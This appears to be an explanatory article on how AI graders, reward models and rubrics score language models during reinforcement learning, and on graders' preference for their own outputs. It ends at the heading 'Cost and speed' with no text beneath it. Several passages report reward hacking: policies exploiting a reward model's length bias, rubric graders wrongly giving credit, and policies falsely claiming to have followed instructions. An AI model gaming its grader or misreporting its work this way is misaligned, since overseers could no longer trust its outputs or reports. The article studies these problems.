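# AI Graders in the Reinforcement Learning of Language Models, and Their Preference for Their Own Outputs

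## How do grades shape a language model during post-training?

A large language model is a program that continues text, which it learns to do in pretraining by predicting the text of a very large collection. All later training is called post-training. A growing part of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, a grader scores the answers, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make highly graded answers more likely. In early systems, the grades were based on human judgements. Developers now often use an AI model as the grader, sometimes a close relative of the model in training. In many tests, AI graders rate their own text and text by related models above text by others, a tendency researchers call self-preference. Whether self-preference matters for training depends on how grades change the model.

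### From predicting text to earning grades

In pretraining, a language model reads the start of a passage and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The resulting model has learned many facts but answers questions badly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model named George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, a gambling law and the 2009 calendar.

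In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to predict those answers. The method is the same as in pretraining, except that the model learns only from predicting the answer's tokens, not the prompt's. This teaches it the format of question and reply. If asked for the capital of France, a pretrained model might continue with quiz questions about Germany and Italy, but the fine-tuned model answers that it is Paris.

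In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers instead of imitating a supplied one, and training uses a grade for each whole answer to make some answers more likely and others less likely. Researchers call the model in training the policy, because they treat it as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. The reward is the number an answer receives, and the grader is whatever assigns that number. Lambert explains reinforcement learning with a thermostat that earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. That reward depends on a fact about the room that a thermometer can measure. No instrument measures the quality of an essay, so developers have to build a grader, and the policy learns from the grader's mistakes as well as its accurate grades.

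### One training step

A widely used procedure is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). They applied it to about 144,000 mathematics questions. One step goes like this:

1. The procedure draws a batch of prompts and keeps a copy of the policy as it stands.
2. The policy writes several answers to each prompt (64 in DeepSeek's run). It picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the answers differ.
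3. The grader gives every answer a reward.
4. The procedure compares each reward with the others for the same prompt and computes an "advantage".
5. The update changes the policy so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

The rule for the advantage is short:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

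Suppose four answers to one prompt receive the grades 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The mean is 0.6, so the grades differ from it by +0.3, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.3. The squares of these differences average 0.05, so the standard deviation is the square root of 0.05, or about 0.224. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives advantages of about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026), a paper on video reasoning, defines the standard deviation this way, averaging the squares over all the answers. Dividing the sum of squares by three instead of four would give advantages of about ±1.16 and ±0.39, in the same order.

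An answer's advantage depends only on how its grade compares with the others in its group. If a harsh grader takes 0.2 off all four grades, the advantages don't change. All the answers in a group come from the same policy, so a grader's preference for that policy's writing affects the update only if it raises some grades more than others. The right-hand columns below show what happens if the grader adds 0.3 to answer C, say because C's phrasing resembles the grader's own.

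| Answer | Grade | Advantage | Grade with the bonus | Advantage with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | +1.34 | 0.9 | +0.99 |
| B | 0.7 | +0.45 | 0.7 | +0.11 |
| C | 0.5 | −0.45 | 0.8 | +0.55 |
| D | 0.3 | −1.34 | 0.3 | −1.65 |

The update now makes C more likely instead of less likely. Its effect on B shrinks by about three quarters, even though B's grade has not changed.

Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the size of the gaps between grades. Grades of 0.63, 0.61, 0.59 and 0.57 produce the same four advantages as 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, so a very slight preference in the grader has as much effect as a strong one when nothing larger separates the answers. If all the grades are equal, the model learns nothing from the group. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that a group with nearly uniform scores contributes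 almost nothing to the update, however many of its answers were wrong.

Some methods don't divide by the standard deviation. Liu and colleagues, in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), showed that the division gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the policy. Suppose eight answers each score 1 if right and 0 if wrong. With seven right and one wrong, the standard deviation is about 0.33, so dividing by it triples every distance from the mean. With four right and four wrong, it is 0.5, so the distances only double. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, uses the undivided distance from the mean. *What Broke & Why* (2026) goes further, describing advantages as larger for prompts whose answers are nearly all right or nearly all wrong than for evenly split ones. In this example, that is true of the single wrong answer (2.65 against 1) but not of the average answer in the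 group (0.66 against 1). Lambert sees a drawback to dropping the division too, since a hard question that the policy got right just once may be the one most worth learning from. When an AI grader gives fractional grades, dropping the division also keeps a slight preference in those grades from being magnified.

The update multiplies each answer's advantage by the ratio of the answer's new probability to its old one, then adjusts the policy to increase the total. Two mechanisms limit how far the policy moves. Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability further once it has moved a set fraction in the desired direction from its value under the saved copy. The KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence it measures, grows as the policy drifts from an earlier reference version of itself.

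In the basic form of GRPO, every token of an answer receives the same advantage. A good grade for a correct conclusion therefore also reinforces the opening sentence, layout and phrasing of the same answer. Over many groups, the effects on features unrelated to the grade should roughly cancel out, but the effects on a feature that the grader rewards even slightly will accumulate.

In *DeepSeekMath*, reinforcement learning made the majority answer among several samples right more often, but it did not increase the share of questions for which at least one sample was right. The researchers concluded that training had mostly made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce. The model had 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and received a modest amount of training. Lambert, who has long described post-training as drawing out what a model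 already contains, now thinks this view will probably hold only for light training, not for the compute-heavy training of frontier models.

### How human comparisons become a reward model

One pass over DeepSeek's 144,000 questions, with 64 answers each, requires more than nine million grades. No team of people can supply that many, and they cannot grade the answers in advance because the policy generates them during training. The classic solution is to have people judge a sample of answers, then train a model, called a reward model, to predict their judgements.

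People usually compare answers instead of scoring them one at a time. As Lambert explains, telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. The preferred answer may still be incorrect, since it only has to be better than the answers it was compared with.

The reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it reads a prompt and an answer and puts out one number, the score. A formula known as the Bradley–Terry model turns two scores into a prediction about a person's choice:

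probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises that to about 73%, two points to 88% and three points to 95%. For each human comparison, training adjusts the reward model to raise the probability of the choice the person made, by minimizing the negative logarithm of that probability. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change the probabilities. The group-relative rule also ignores such constants.

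The method took a recognizably modern form at OpenAI in 2020. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts. Paid labelers spent thousands of hours comparing summaries for training, and the published dataset holds 64,832 of these comparisons. The team trained a reward model on such comparisons, then used it to score one million summaries during reinforcement learning, or about fifteen machine grades for every human comparison. People preferred the summaries of the resulting model with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only with supervised fine-tuning.

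Two years later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method from summaries to instructions of all kinds. The three stages used to train the resulting model, InstructGPT, became the standard account of reinforcement learning from human feedback. About 40 contractors did the human work. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, used some 13,000 prompts with demonstrations. In the second, labelers ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and a ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons. The third stage, reinforcement learning, used 31,000 prompts without human labels, and a model graded the answers.

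In the classic form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, people made the original judgments, but a reward model trained on those judgments gave most of the grades that trained the policy. For InstructGPT, OpenAI built both the policy and the reward model from GPT-3 models. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labelers whose work they had trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other labelers. These figures are close to how often the labelers agreed with one another, which was on 72.6% of comparisons.

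Such an average can still hide a consistent bias. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether the reward model scored the edited version higher. When the edits shortened the summary, their larger reward model did so only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for human evaluators. The reward model was biased towards length, and the policies learned to write longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered the preference for the policies' summaries over the human-written ones by about five percentage points, but the larger policy's summaries were still preferred around 65% of the time.

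### People, programs and AI graders

Human judgement is one of three sources of reward. A second is a program that checks the answer, for instance by running a unit test on code or matching a final number against a known solution. Researchers call the resulting reward a verifiable reward. Such a program does not favour anyone's prose style, but it cannot grade writing that has no checkable answer, such as a condolence letter. *DeepSeekMath* combined sources by scoring answers with a reward model trained on data from a rule that checked correctness.

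The third source is an AI grader, a model that reads the answer and grades it, sometimes using a rubric (a list of weighted criteria). Models can also replace human labelers in making the comparisons that train a reward model, which is one form of AI feedback. Cost is one reason to use models. Lambert writes that a smaller contract for human preference data costs about $500,000 and reports that many teams new to the method use no human data. The proportions of human and AI preference data used to train the latest models are not public.

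As machines take over grading, people move from being *in the loop*, where they give the grades themselves, to being *on the loop*, where they design, audit and adjust an automated grading process. The 2020 summarization project had people in both roles.

Labelers worked on a website that OpenAI had built for the purpose. They first read the candidate summaries without the original post and wrote down what each seemed to mean. Then they compared the summaries and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better. These ratings became training data for the reward model.

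The researchers, who were on the loop, wrote the labelers' instructions, measured how often labelers agreed with them, and audited the reward model. In one audit, they trained a series of policies against an early reward model, varying the KL penalty to control how hard each policy was optimized. Labelers then compared the policies' summaries with the reference summaries. Light training improved the summaries. With harder training, the labelers' preference for them fell increasingly below the reward model's predictions, until labelers tended to prefer the summaries it scored lower. This was an early case of what researchers now call reward hacking. A sample of summaries was enough to reveal the problem, because a person can read a Reddit post and a summary of fewer than 48 tokens and tell whether they match. Stiennon and colleagues also considered tasks where people cannot easily make that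 judgment, and suggested training AI systems to help with the evaluation as one approach.

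## How does an AI model produce the grade?

An AI grader is usually an ordinary language model. The training software inserts the task and the policy's answer into a template of written instructions, sends it to the grader and converts the reply into a number. Designs differ in what else the grader receives, what it returns and how much people have decided in advance.

### A complete example

OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide, written for customers who want to train an OpenAI model on a task of their own, prints a grader's prompt in full. In its example, the model o4-mini learns to answer questions about the security practices of a fictional company, Copernicus. It has to return a verdict ("yes", "no" or "needs review") and a short explanation. A program compares the verdict with the correct one and returns 1 or 0. A second model, GPT-4o, grades the explanation from 0 to 1. GPT-4o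 reads:

- instructions to judge how accurate the explanation is
- a five-step scale, from 1.0 for a correct explanation fully in line with company policy down to 0.0 for a completely wrong one
- the policy document
- two sample topics, each with four answers and their grades
- a reference explanation prepared before training
- the explanation o4-mini has just written

One sample topic is encryption, where the policy covers encryption of stored data but not of data in transit. An answer that points out the gap and asks for a review gets 1.0, while one that claims both kinds of encryption gets 0.5. The verdict and the explanation each count for half of the reward, so a correct verdict with a 0.5 explanation earns 0.75. GPT-4o's prompt leaves out the question o4-mini was answering, so GPT-4o can check the explanation only against the policy and the reference.

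According to OpenAI's *Graders* guide, the software asks the grader for a list of reasoning steps and a number, and counts any reply without a number as 0. People supply the scale, the sample grades, the reference explanations and the weights. The guide recommends testing the grader on answers that experts have already ranked, to see whether its scores put them in the same order, and revising the prompt as new problem cases turn up. OpenAI is now closing the service. According to its *Deprecations* page, organizations that had never used fine-tuning lost access in May 2026, and the remaining customers cannot start new jobs from January 6, 2027.

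### Choosing between two answers

Graders of this kind score one answer at a time, whereas an influential earlier design had the model compare two. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant at Anthropic to avoid harmful answers. They used human labels for helpfulness but none for harm. Instead, they wrote a short list of principles, which they called a constitution, and had a model apply it.

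They first prepared the policy by supervised fine-tuning. An assistant answered harmful prompts, criticized its own answers in the light of a principle and rewrote them, and the policy learned from the rewritten versions. The comparisons came next:

1. The policy writes two answers to a harmful prompt.
2. The software draws one of 16 principles at random. One of them asks for the less harmful answer, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".
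3. A separate "feedback model" reads a few worked examples, then the conversation, the principle and the two answers, labelled (A) and (B). The prompt breaks off just where the choice should follow.
4. The software looks up how probable the feedback model finds (A) and (B) as the next piece of text, and rescales the two probabilities to add up to 1. For example, 0.3 and 0.1 would become 0.75 and 0.25.
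5. The rescaled probabilities become the label for that comparison.

The team produced 182,831 comparisons this way and mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. They trained a reward model on the mixture, and the rest of training proceeded as it had for InstructGPT. The feedback model, like the people who made the human comparisons, influenced reinforcement learning only through the reward model.

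Fractional labels worked much better than labels rounded to 0 or 1. A fraction near 0.5 means the feedback model had little preference between the two answers, and rounding loses that information. In a variant of the method, the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing. It usually settled on one answer in its reasoning, which pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues limited these labels to between 0.4 and 0.6, because without the limit the policy learned to give more extreme responses.

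Human judgment about harm thus came mainly from the 16 principles and the worked examples. The researchers described their choice of principles as fairly ad hoc and thought a larger group should redevelop them. They also tested beforehand whether models could pick the better answer in 438 pairs that the researchers had already judged. Larger models chose correctly more often, and step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy further.

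Crowdworkers later rated the finished assistant as less harmful than assistants trained on human labels. Part of that advantage may come from a change of instructions, because these crowdworkers were told to prefer answers that engaged with a sensitive question over evasive ones, whereas the people who wrote the older labels had probably favored evasion.

### One model as writer and grader

In Constitutional AI, the grader stayed fixed while the policy changed. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used one model both to write answers and to grade them, so training the writer also changed the grader. They started from Llama 2 70B, a pretrained model from Meta, and taught it both jobs by supervised fine-tuning. They used 3,200 human-written examples to teach writing. To teach grading, they used 1,630 examples in which a model had written a short justification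 and a score, keeping only those whose scores put the answers in the same order as human rankings.

In each round of training, a fixed model wrote new prompts, and the model in training wrote four answers to each. The model in training then scored each of its answers from 0 to 5 three times, and the researchers used the average. The best and worst answers became a training pair, unless their scores were equal. The researchers trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one without a separate reward model. The first round used 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942.

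To score an answer, the model read it along with the prompt and a description of what earned each point. The first three points were for relevance, coverage and usefulness. To earn the fourth, an answer had to be direct, comprehensive, well organized and "clearly written from an AI Assistant's perspective". The human-written instructions therefore made sounding like an AI assistant part of the grade, regardless of any preference the model itself had.

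GPT-4 compared the models from successive rounds and judged the model from the first round of self-grading better than its predecessor on 55.5% of test prompts and worse on 11.7%, with the rest tied. The second round produced a similar further gain. The model's scores also came to match human rankings more closely. Mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve, so Yuan and colleagues concluded that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has.

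Later work has dropped the human examples and returned to comparisons. *SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains Qwen3-8B, a model from Alibaba, using only prompts. The model writes four answers to each prompt, which makes six possible pairs, and judges every pair four times. The two answers swap places in half of these judgments, because graders often favour an answer for its position. An answer's reward is proportional to the number of judgments it wins. To keep answers from winning because they are long, the researchers ignore pairs in which the answers' lengths differ by more than about 20% and give shorter winners a larger reward.

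SERL also trains the model as a grader. It ranks the four answers by their win rates, then gives each judgment a reward of +1 if it agrees with that ranking and −1 if it contradicts it. This reward measures consistency rather than accuracy. A model that consistently preferred florid answers would earn the maximum reward as a grader, because the ranking comes from its own preferences.

Ou and colleagues tested the trained model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which an AI grader compares a model's answers with a standard set. Qwen3-8B's length-corrected win rate rose from 52.37% to 59.90%. The earlier self-rewarding method, which they ran without its human examples, reached 51.29%, slightly below the starting point. This suggests that the small human dataset accounted for much of the original method's improvement. The results do not show that the newer method produces a better grader by human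 standards, because AI models also graded the test.

### Reasoning before the verdict

A reward model trained on human comparisons returns a score with no explanation. Newer graders write an assessment before stating a verdict, so that the verdict can build on the analysis. Training data for these graders is hard to find because few large collections of human preferences record why people preferred one answer to another.

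*GRAM-R²* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) uses a helper model to write reasons for comparisons that lack them. The helper was trained on about 40,500 comparisons with written reasons, learning to explain a verdict it was given. It then explained a million comparisons that had only a verdict, and the grader learned from these to write an explanation followed by a choice. In each of three further rounds, the grader chose between answers in half a million new pairs, the helper explained the choices, and the grader trained on the results. A majority vote over repeated choices and a confidence threshold removed doubtful cases.

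The finished grader, built on Llama 3.1 8B, scored 10.1 percentage points higher on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, than an ordinary score-only model, and 6.9 points higher than a grader that wrote its verdict without reasons. However, the explanations it learned from all justified a verdict already given, so they may not show how anyone reached that verdict.

Reinforcement learning can train a grader without written reasons to learn from. In *J4R*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) treat the grader as the policy, the model being trained. It reads a question and two answers, writes a critique and ends with "A" or "B". A program rewards it if the letter matches a known verdict. The critique is not rewarded directly, but critiques that tend to lead to correct verdicts become more likely.

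Xu and colleagues found that this training alone did not remove the effect of answer order. On hard reasoning problems, graders often changed their choice when the two answers were swapped, which the researchers took as a sign of guessing. If a grader always picks the first answer, its attempts at a pair shown in one order are either all correct or all wrong, so they all receive the same reward and the grader learns nothing from them.

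They solve this by computing advantages across both orders together as well as within each. In this example, the mean reward over the two orders is one half, so picking the first answer gets a positive advantage when that answer is better and a negative one when it is worse. The resulting 7-billion-parameter grader beat GPT-4o by 6.7% on tests of judging reasoning.

The known verdicts can also come from models instead of people. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a grader at Huawei for questions about images. Several frontier models marked sample answers against a list of criteria, and the median mark for each criterion was treated as correct. The grader was rewarded for matching these marks and for replying in the required format. Its written reasoning did not affect the reward. The grader reached 95.0% accuracy per criterion on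 a held-out test, but because it was trained to match other models' marks, it could have learned biases those models share.

### Marking a list of criteria

A rubric splits the grade into smaller questions. Weights are positive for things the answer should contain and negative for things it should avoid. The grader reads the prompt, the answer and the criteria, and marks whether each criterion applies. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the reward like this:

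reward = (weights of desired criteria met + absolute weights of undesired criteria avoided) ÷ sum of all absolute weights

Suppose the question is how to treat a minor burn, and the rubric has three criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Correct marking | Points | Points with one wrong credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends cool running water | 5 | met | 5 | 5 |
| Explains when to see a doctor | 3 | missed | 0 | 3 |
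| Recommends putting butter on the burn | −2 | avoided | 2 | 2 |
| Total out of 10 | | | 7 | 10 |

The correct reward is 0.7. If the grader mistakes a remark that burns can be serious for advice about seeing a doctor, the reward becomes 1.0. Training then doesn't reward the policy for adding the missing advice, because its answer already has the highest possible grade. An answer of only "I don't know" would earn 0.2 for not recommending butter.

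*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives another common formula. It subtracts the weight of any undesired criterion that applies, divides by the sum of the positive weights alone and limits the result to between 0 and 1. The burn answer earns 5/8, or 0.625, and 1.0 with the wrong credit. Under GRPO, the two formulas usually lead to the same update, because one is a shifted and rescaled version of the other and neither change affects the advantage. They differ only when the penalties exceed the credits. For example, an answer that recommends only butter gets 0, the same as "I don't know", whereas the first formula ranks it lower.

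Weaker graders often give credit wrongly. Mahmoud and colleagues had several models mark answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts, and compared the marks with the majority verdict of three frontier models. On the medical prompts, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B disagreed with the majority on about 8% of criteria, wrongly giving credit on 4.8% and wrongly withholding it on 3.2%. GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper model, wrongly gave credit on 10.3% of the medical criteria and 19.8% of the science criteria. Qwen3-30B-A3B wrongly gave credit on 37.1% of the medical criteria but wrongly withheld it on only 1.0%. The majority verdict also comes from AI models, but those three models agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other.

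A weighted sum also lets easy criteria make up for a missed vital one. One medical question in *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. A standard formula yields 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The rubric's seven criteria have weights of 5, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2 and −1. An answer that used the formula correctly, cited the patient's data, noted the severity and then recommended the full dose without a warning could collect 10 of the 23 points, or 0.43, even though its central recommendation would be unsafe.

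Yu and colleagues divide criteria into essential and additional ones. An answer that fails one essential criterion, or only partly meets two, gets a reward of 0. When a criterion asks for a definite value, such as a time shown in an image, a model finds the value in the answer and a program, rather than the AI grader, compares it with the target. The model isn't given the target, so it cannot copy it. An AI grader scores the remaining criteria 0, 0.5 or 1. It isn't given the image, because with the image it might work out the solution itself and credit an answer that never stated it.

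### What the format changes

| Format | What the grader reads | What it returns | How this becomes a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two answers | The prompt, both answers and sometimes a principle | A or B, or a probability for each | It trains a reward model, or the share of wins serves as the reward |
| Scoring one answer | The prompt, one answer, a scale and sometimes a reference answer | A number, such as 0 to 5 or 1 to 10 | The number serves as the reward, or selects a best and a worst answer |
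| Marking criteria | The prompt, one answer and the list of criteria | Met or not met for each criterion | The weighted share of points serves as the reward |

Ou and colleagues favor comparisons, arguing that models, like people, find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to score one. Scoring on a scale also tends to produce ties. In Yuan and colleagues' grading examples, for instance, many answers received a 4. A comparison nearly always produces a winner, but when two answers are equally good, even a slight preference for familiar phrasing may decide the result.

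Comparing answers also takes many calls to the grader. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt, and their rubrics had 7.5 criteria on average. Scoring each answer once takes 16 calls. Marking every criterion separately takes about 120, but a single call can mark a whole rubric, as in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which brings the number back to 16. The 16 answers form 120 pairs, so judging each pair four times, as SERL does, would take 480 calls.

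The case for criteria is that narrow questions are easier to answer consistently than a request for an overall rating. Gunjal and colleagues tested this with HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 health conversations with grading criteria written by doctors. They trained the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with different kinds of reward and scored the results on 1,000 held-out prompts:

| What the grader had besides the prompt and the answer | Score on HealthBench |
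|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| Criteria a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Criteria a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Criteria people wrote | 34.8% |

Adding either a reference answer or a set of criteria improved the score by about eight percentage points, and criteria based on a reference answer improved it by twelve. In all five cases, the grader returned a single number from 1 to 10, and it did not mark any criteria one by one. The experiment therefore supports telling a grader what to look for, but not the weighted formula in particular. Gunjal and colleagues also tried the formula, which makes the grade easier to inspect but did somewhat worse overall than the single number. Labelling the criteria by importance, with terms such as "essential" and "optional", made little difference. The score was 37.2% with the labels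 and 38.8% without them.

HealthBench grades by rubric, so it somewhat favours models trained with rubrics. GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, is a fairer test. The relative gain from rubric training over plain scoring was at most 7% there, compared with 31% on HealthBench. Criteria did help graders tell a doctor-approved answer from a deliberately worsened one, and they helped small graders most.

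### Where the criteria come from

Experts can't reasonably write a separate rubric for each of 20,000 prompts, so Gunjal and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o write them from reference answers. These rubrics reflected human judgment to the extent that people had written or checked the reference answers. In newer methods, the model being trained, or an early copy of it, writes the criteria.

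*Compute as Teacher* (Jayalath, Goel and colleagues, 2026) computes rewards without reference answers. The policy writes several answers to a prompt, and a frozen copy of the model from before training merges them into one. The same copy then lists at least five yes-or-no criteria that describe the merged answer. A separate AI grader checks each of the policy's answers against the list, and the reward is the share of criteria met. In the paper's example, a user asks about mild high blood pressure, and one of the five criteria rules out a definite diagnosis. An answer that offers one but meets the other four criteria earns 0.8.

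The merged answer can be better than any of the answers it came from, because it can combine points that only some of them contain. But a mistake shared by all of them can carry over into the merged answer and become a criterion, and the grader would then reward answers for repeating it. Jayalath and colleagues expect criteria to reduce the influence of style, since an answer can recommend exercise in any wording and still meet the criterion. But their example also includes a criterion for an empathetic and appropriate tone, so the rubric can still reward style.

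*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (Mei, Gu and colleagues, 2026) has a model research the task before writing the grading criteria. The model searches over several rounds for relevant facts and common mistakes, then turns what it finds into individual requirements, such as that the answer covers at least two efficient methods or avoids a particular false claim. A separate grader marks each requirement as met or not met, and the reward is the unweighted average of these marks.

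In one version, GPT-5 wrote the criteria. In another, the model in training wrote its own criteria, trained on them and then wrote new ones, for three rounds. After the third round, this model, with about 8 billion parameters, did better on tests of expert knowledge than the one trained with GPT-5's criteria. The first round had improved its reasoning but made it worse at research tasks, and later rounds recovered much of that loss. The self-written criteria had an advantage in this comparison, however, because the model using them went through three rounds of training on its 1,000 tasks and the other model went through only one.

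Even in this version, a separate grader marked the answers. This means the model can't influence whether an answer is judged to meet a criterion, but it can still influence what the criteria reward. If its rubrics reward the kind of answer it already tends to write, even an entirely accurate grader will favour that kind of answer.

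## How far have AI graders replaced human labels?

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, has its model grade its own open-ended answers during training and uses programs to grade most work with a checkable result. Anthropic and OpenAI still pay people to compare and criticize answers. Lambert notes that the proportions of human and AI preference data behind the latest models are not public, so nobody outside these companies can calculate what percentage of human labels has been replaced. Developers' documents do show roughly which jobs models have taken over and which ones people still do.

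### Kimi K2 as its own critic

Moonshot describes its method in *Kimi K2* (2025). In mathematics and coding, a program usually checks the result and gives the reward. For creative writing and open-ended questions, Kimi K2 judges its own answers:

1. During supervised fine-tuning, K2 learns to judge from public and in-house collections of preferences.
2. In reinforcement learning, K2 writes several answers to a prompt.
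3. K2 then acts as the critic, comparing the answers two at a time against a set of rubrics and ranking them.
4. The update makes the answers that K2 prefers more likely.
5. K2 also attempts tasks with checkable results, and the training procedure uses these attempts to keep updating the critic.

Some of the rubrics express the values Moonshot wants its assistant to have, and others aim to prevent reward hacking. Its data team writes more rubrics for particular kinds of instruction. Moonshot can make rubrics mandatory, but "K2 retains the flexibility to weigh them against its internal priors". The verdict therefore partly reflects the model's own preferences, even where people wrote the criteria.

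The fifth step trains the critic on verifiable tasks. If K2 solves an equation eight times and a program finds three of the solutions correct, the critic can learn to rank those three above the other five. The critic therefore gets fresh evidence about right and wrong answers as the policy changes, unlike a grader frozen at the start of training. Moonshot argues that this also improves the critic's judgement on tasks without a checkable result. That seems plausible for a research report, whose quality depends heavily on sound reasoning. It is less clear for a poem, because solved equations don't show which of two fluent poems people would rather read.

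In July 2025, K2 ranked fifth overall and first among open models on LMSYS Arena, a site where users vote on answers without knowing which model wrote them. The ranking was based on more than 3,000 votes. But users were judging the finished model, so we can't tell from their votes how much of the result came from self-critique and how much from the rest of its training.

The critic could still prefer whichever answer sounds most like K2. Moonshot's update doesn't divide by the standard deviation, but this offers limited protection because a ranking already discards the size of the differences between answers.

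Seven months later, Moonshot had extended AI grading beyond conversation. According to *Kimi K2.5* (2026), programs still check the outcome of reasoning and agent tasks, but AI graders now also judge the quality of work by coding agents, search agents and agents that produce finished artifacts, as well as chat responses. Their criteria include helpfulness, the right level of detail and how good an artifact looks. Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics to make it harder for the policy to exploit any one of them.

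Kimi K2 checks K2.5's answers to some visual puzzles. Moonshot built K2.5 by training K2 further, so the grader is an earlier version of the policy.

### From prompts to the final review

Grading is one step in a longer process, and developers now use AI models at every step. The table shows what Moonshot reports for Kimi K2.

| Step | Work done by models and programs | Work done by people |
|---|---|---|
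| Prompts | Models write new instructions and disguise harmful requests to test the policy's safety | Experts write complex instructions and choose the harmful requests that models start from |
| Practice environments | Models invent tools and play the users, and a simulator produces the tools' replies | Programmers wrote some of the unit tests that check code |
| Rubrics | Moonshot's software pairs each simulated task with a rubric | The data team writes rubrics for particular kinds of instruction |
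| Grades | Programs check results, K2 ranks open-ended answers, and another model looks for unsupported factual claims | Experts supply some of the known answers to mathematics and science questions |
| Data filtering | AI judges discard poor examples, and the policy's success rate identifies questions of moderate difficulty | People judge some of the examples for supervised fine-tuning |
| Review of results | Software generates attacks on the finished model and analyzes its replies | Users vote on its answers |

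The training data for tool use involves the least human work. Moonshot collected more than 3,000 real tools from the code-sharing site GitHub and generated over 20,000 synthetic ones, along with thousands of agents to use them. Each agent received tasks with a rubric, and an AI judge kept only the attempts that met the rubric's criteria, so nobody had to read individual attempts. The attempts it kept became examples for supervised fine-tuning, so an AI judge's preferences can influence a model before reinforcement learning begins. Moonshot acknowledges that simulations are imperfect, and for coding it adds real environments in which the model's code has to pass tests. It can run more than 10,000 of these environments at once.

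Moonshot uses both programs and AI graders to grade instruction following. It also added another automated check for answers in which the policy falsely claims to have followed an instruction. A grader that accepts such claims without checking them would reward the policy for making them.

People also have to anticipate how a reward will go wrong, even when a program can calculate it. Moonshot trained K2.5 to divide tasks among subagents, which are other models working under its direction. Models trained this way tend to end up doing all the work themselves, so the researchers added a reward for starting subagents. Because a model could earn that reward by starting many subagents without dividing the task sensibly, they also rewarded completed subtasks. Over the course of training, they reduced both rewards to zero, leaving only the reward for the final result.

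Rubric writing has also become partly automatic. Gunjal and colleagues had OpenAI models write each rubric criterion and choose its weight. They instructed the models to treat the reference answer only as guidance, since even an ideal answer might not cover everything. The models could therefore add requirements that no person had written down.

Anthropic discloses much less about its grading. Its *System Cards* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) and Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) introduce the training process in nearly identical words. The training data included text generated by other models, and post-training aimed to align the assistant's behavior with the values in Claude's constitution. Crowd workers helped through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". These passages don't give the number of workers or comparisons, or the share of rewards that came from AI graders.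 Anthropic pioneered AI feedback on harmfulness in 2022, but these passages don't show how closely its current method resembles that one.

The cards describe the review of finished models in far more detail, and that review also combines automated and human work. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic ran an automated audit of the model's behavior and brought in outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute. For Sonnet 5, it ran only automated tests of chemical and biological risk, without expert red-teaming or trials with human participants, because it judged the model less capable than others it had already assessed.

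Moonshot discloses more about where its rewards come from, but its accounts of post-training for K2 and K2.5 also omit how many grades or comparisons came from people. Even a count would be hard to interpret, because one rubric written by a person may determine thousands of automated grades, while a single human comparison may be one of tens of thousands used to train a reward model.

### Cost and speed

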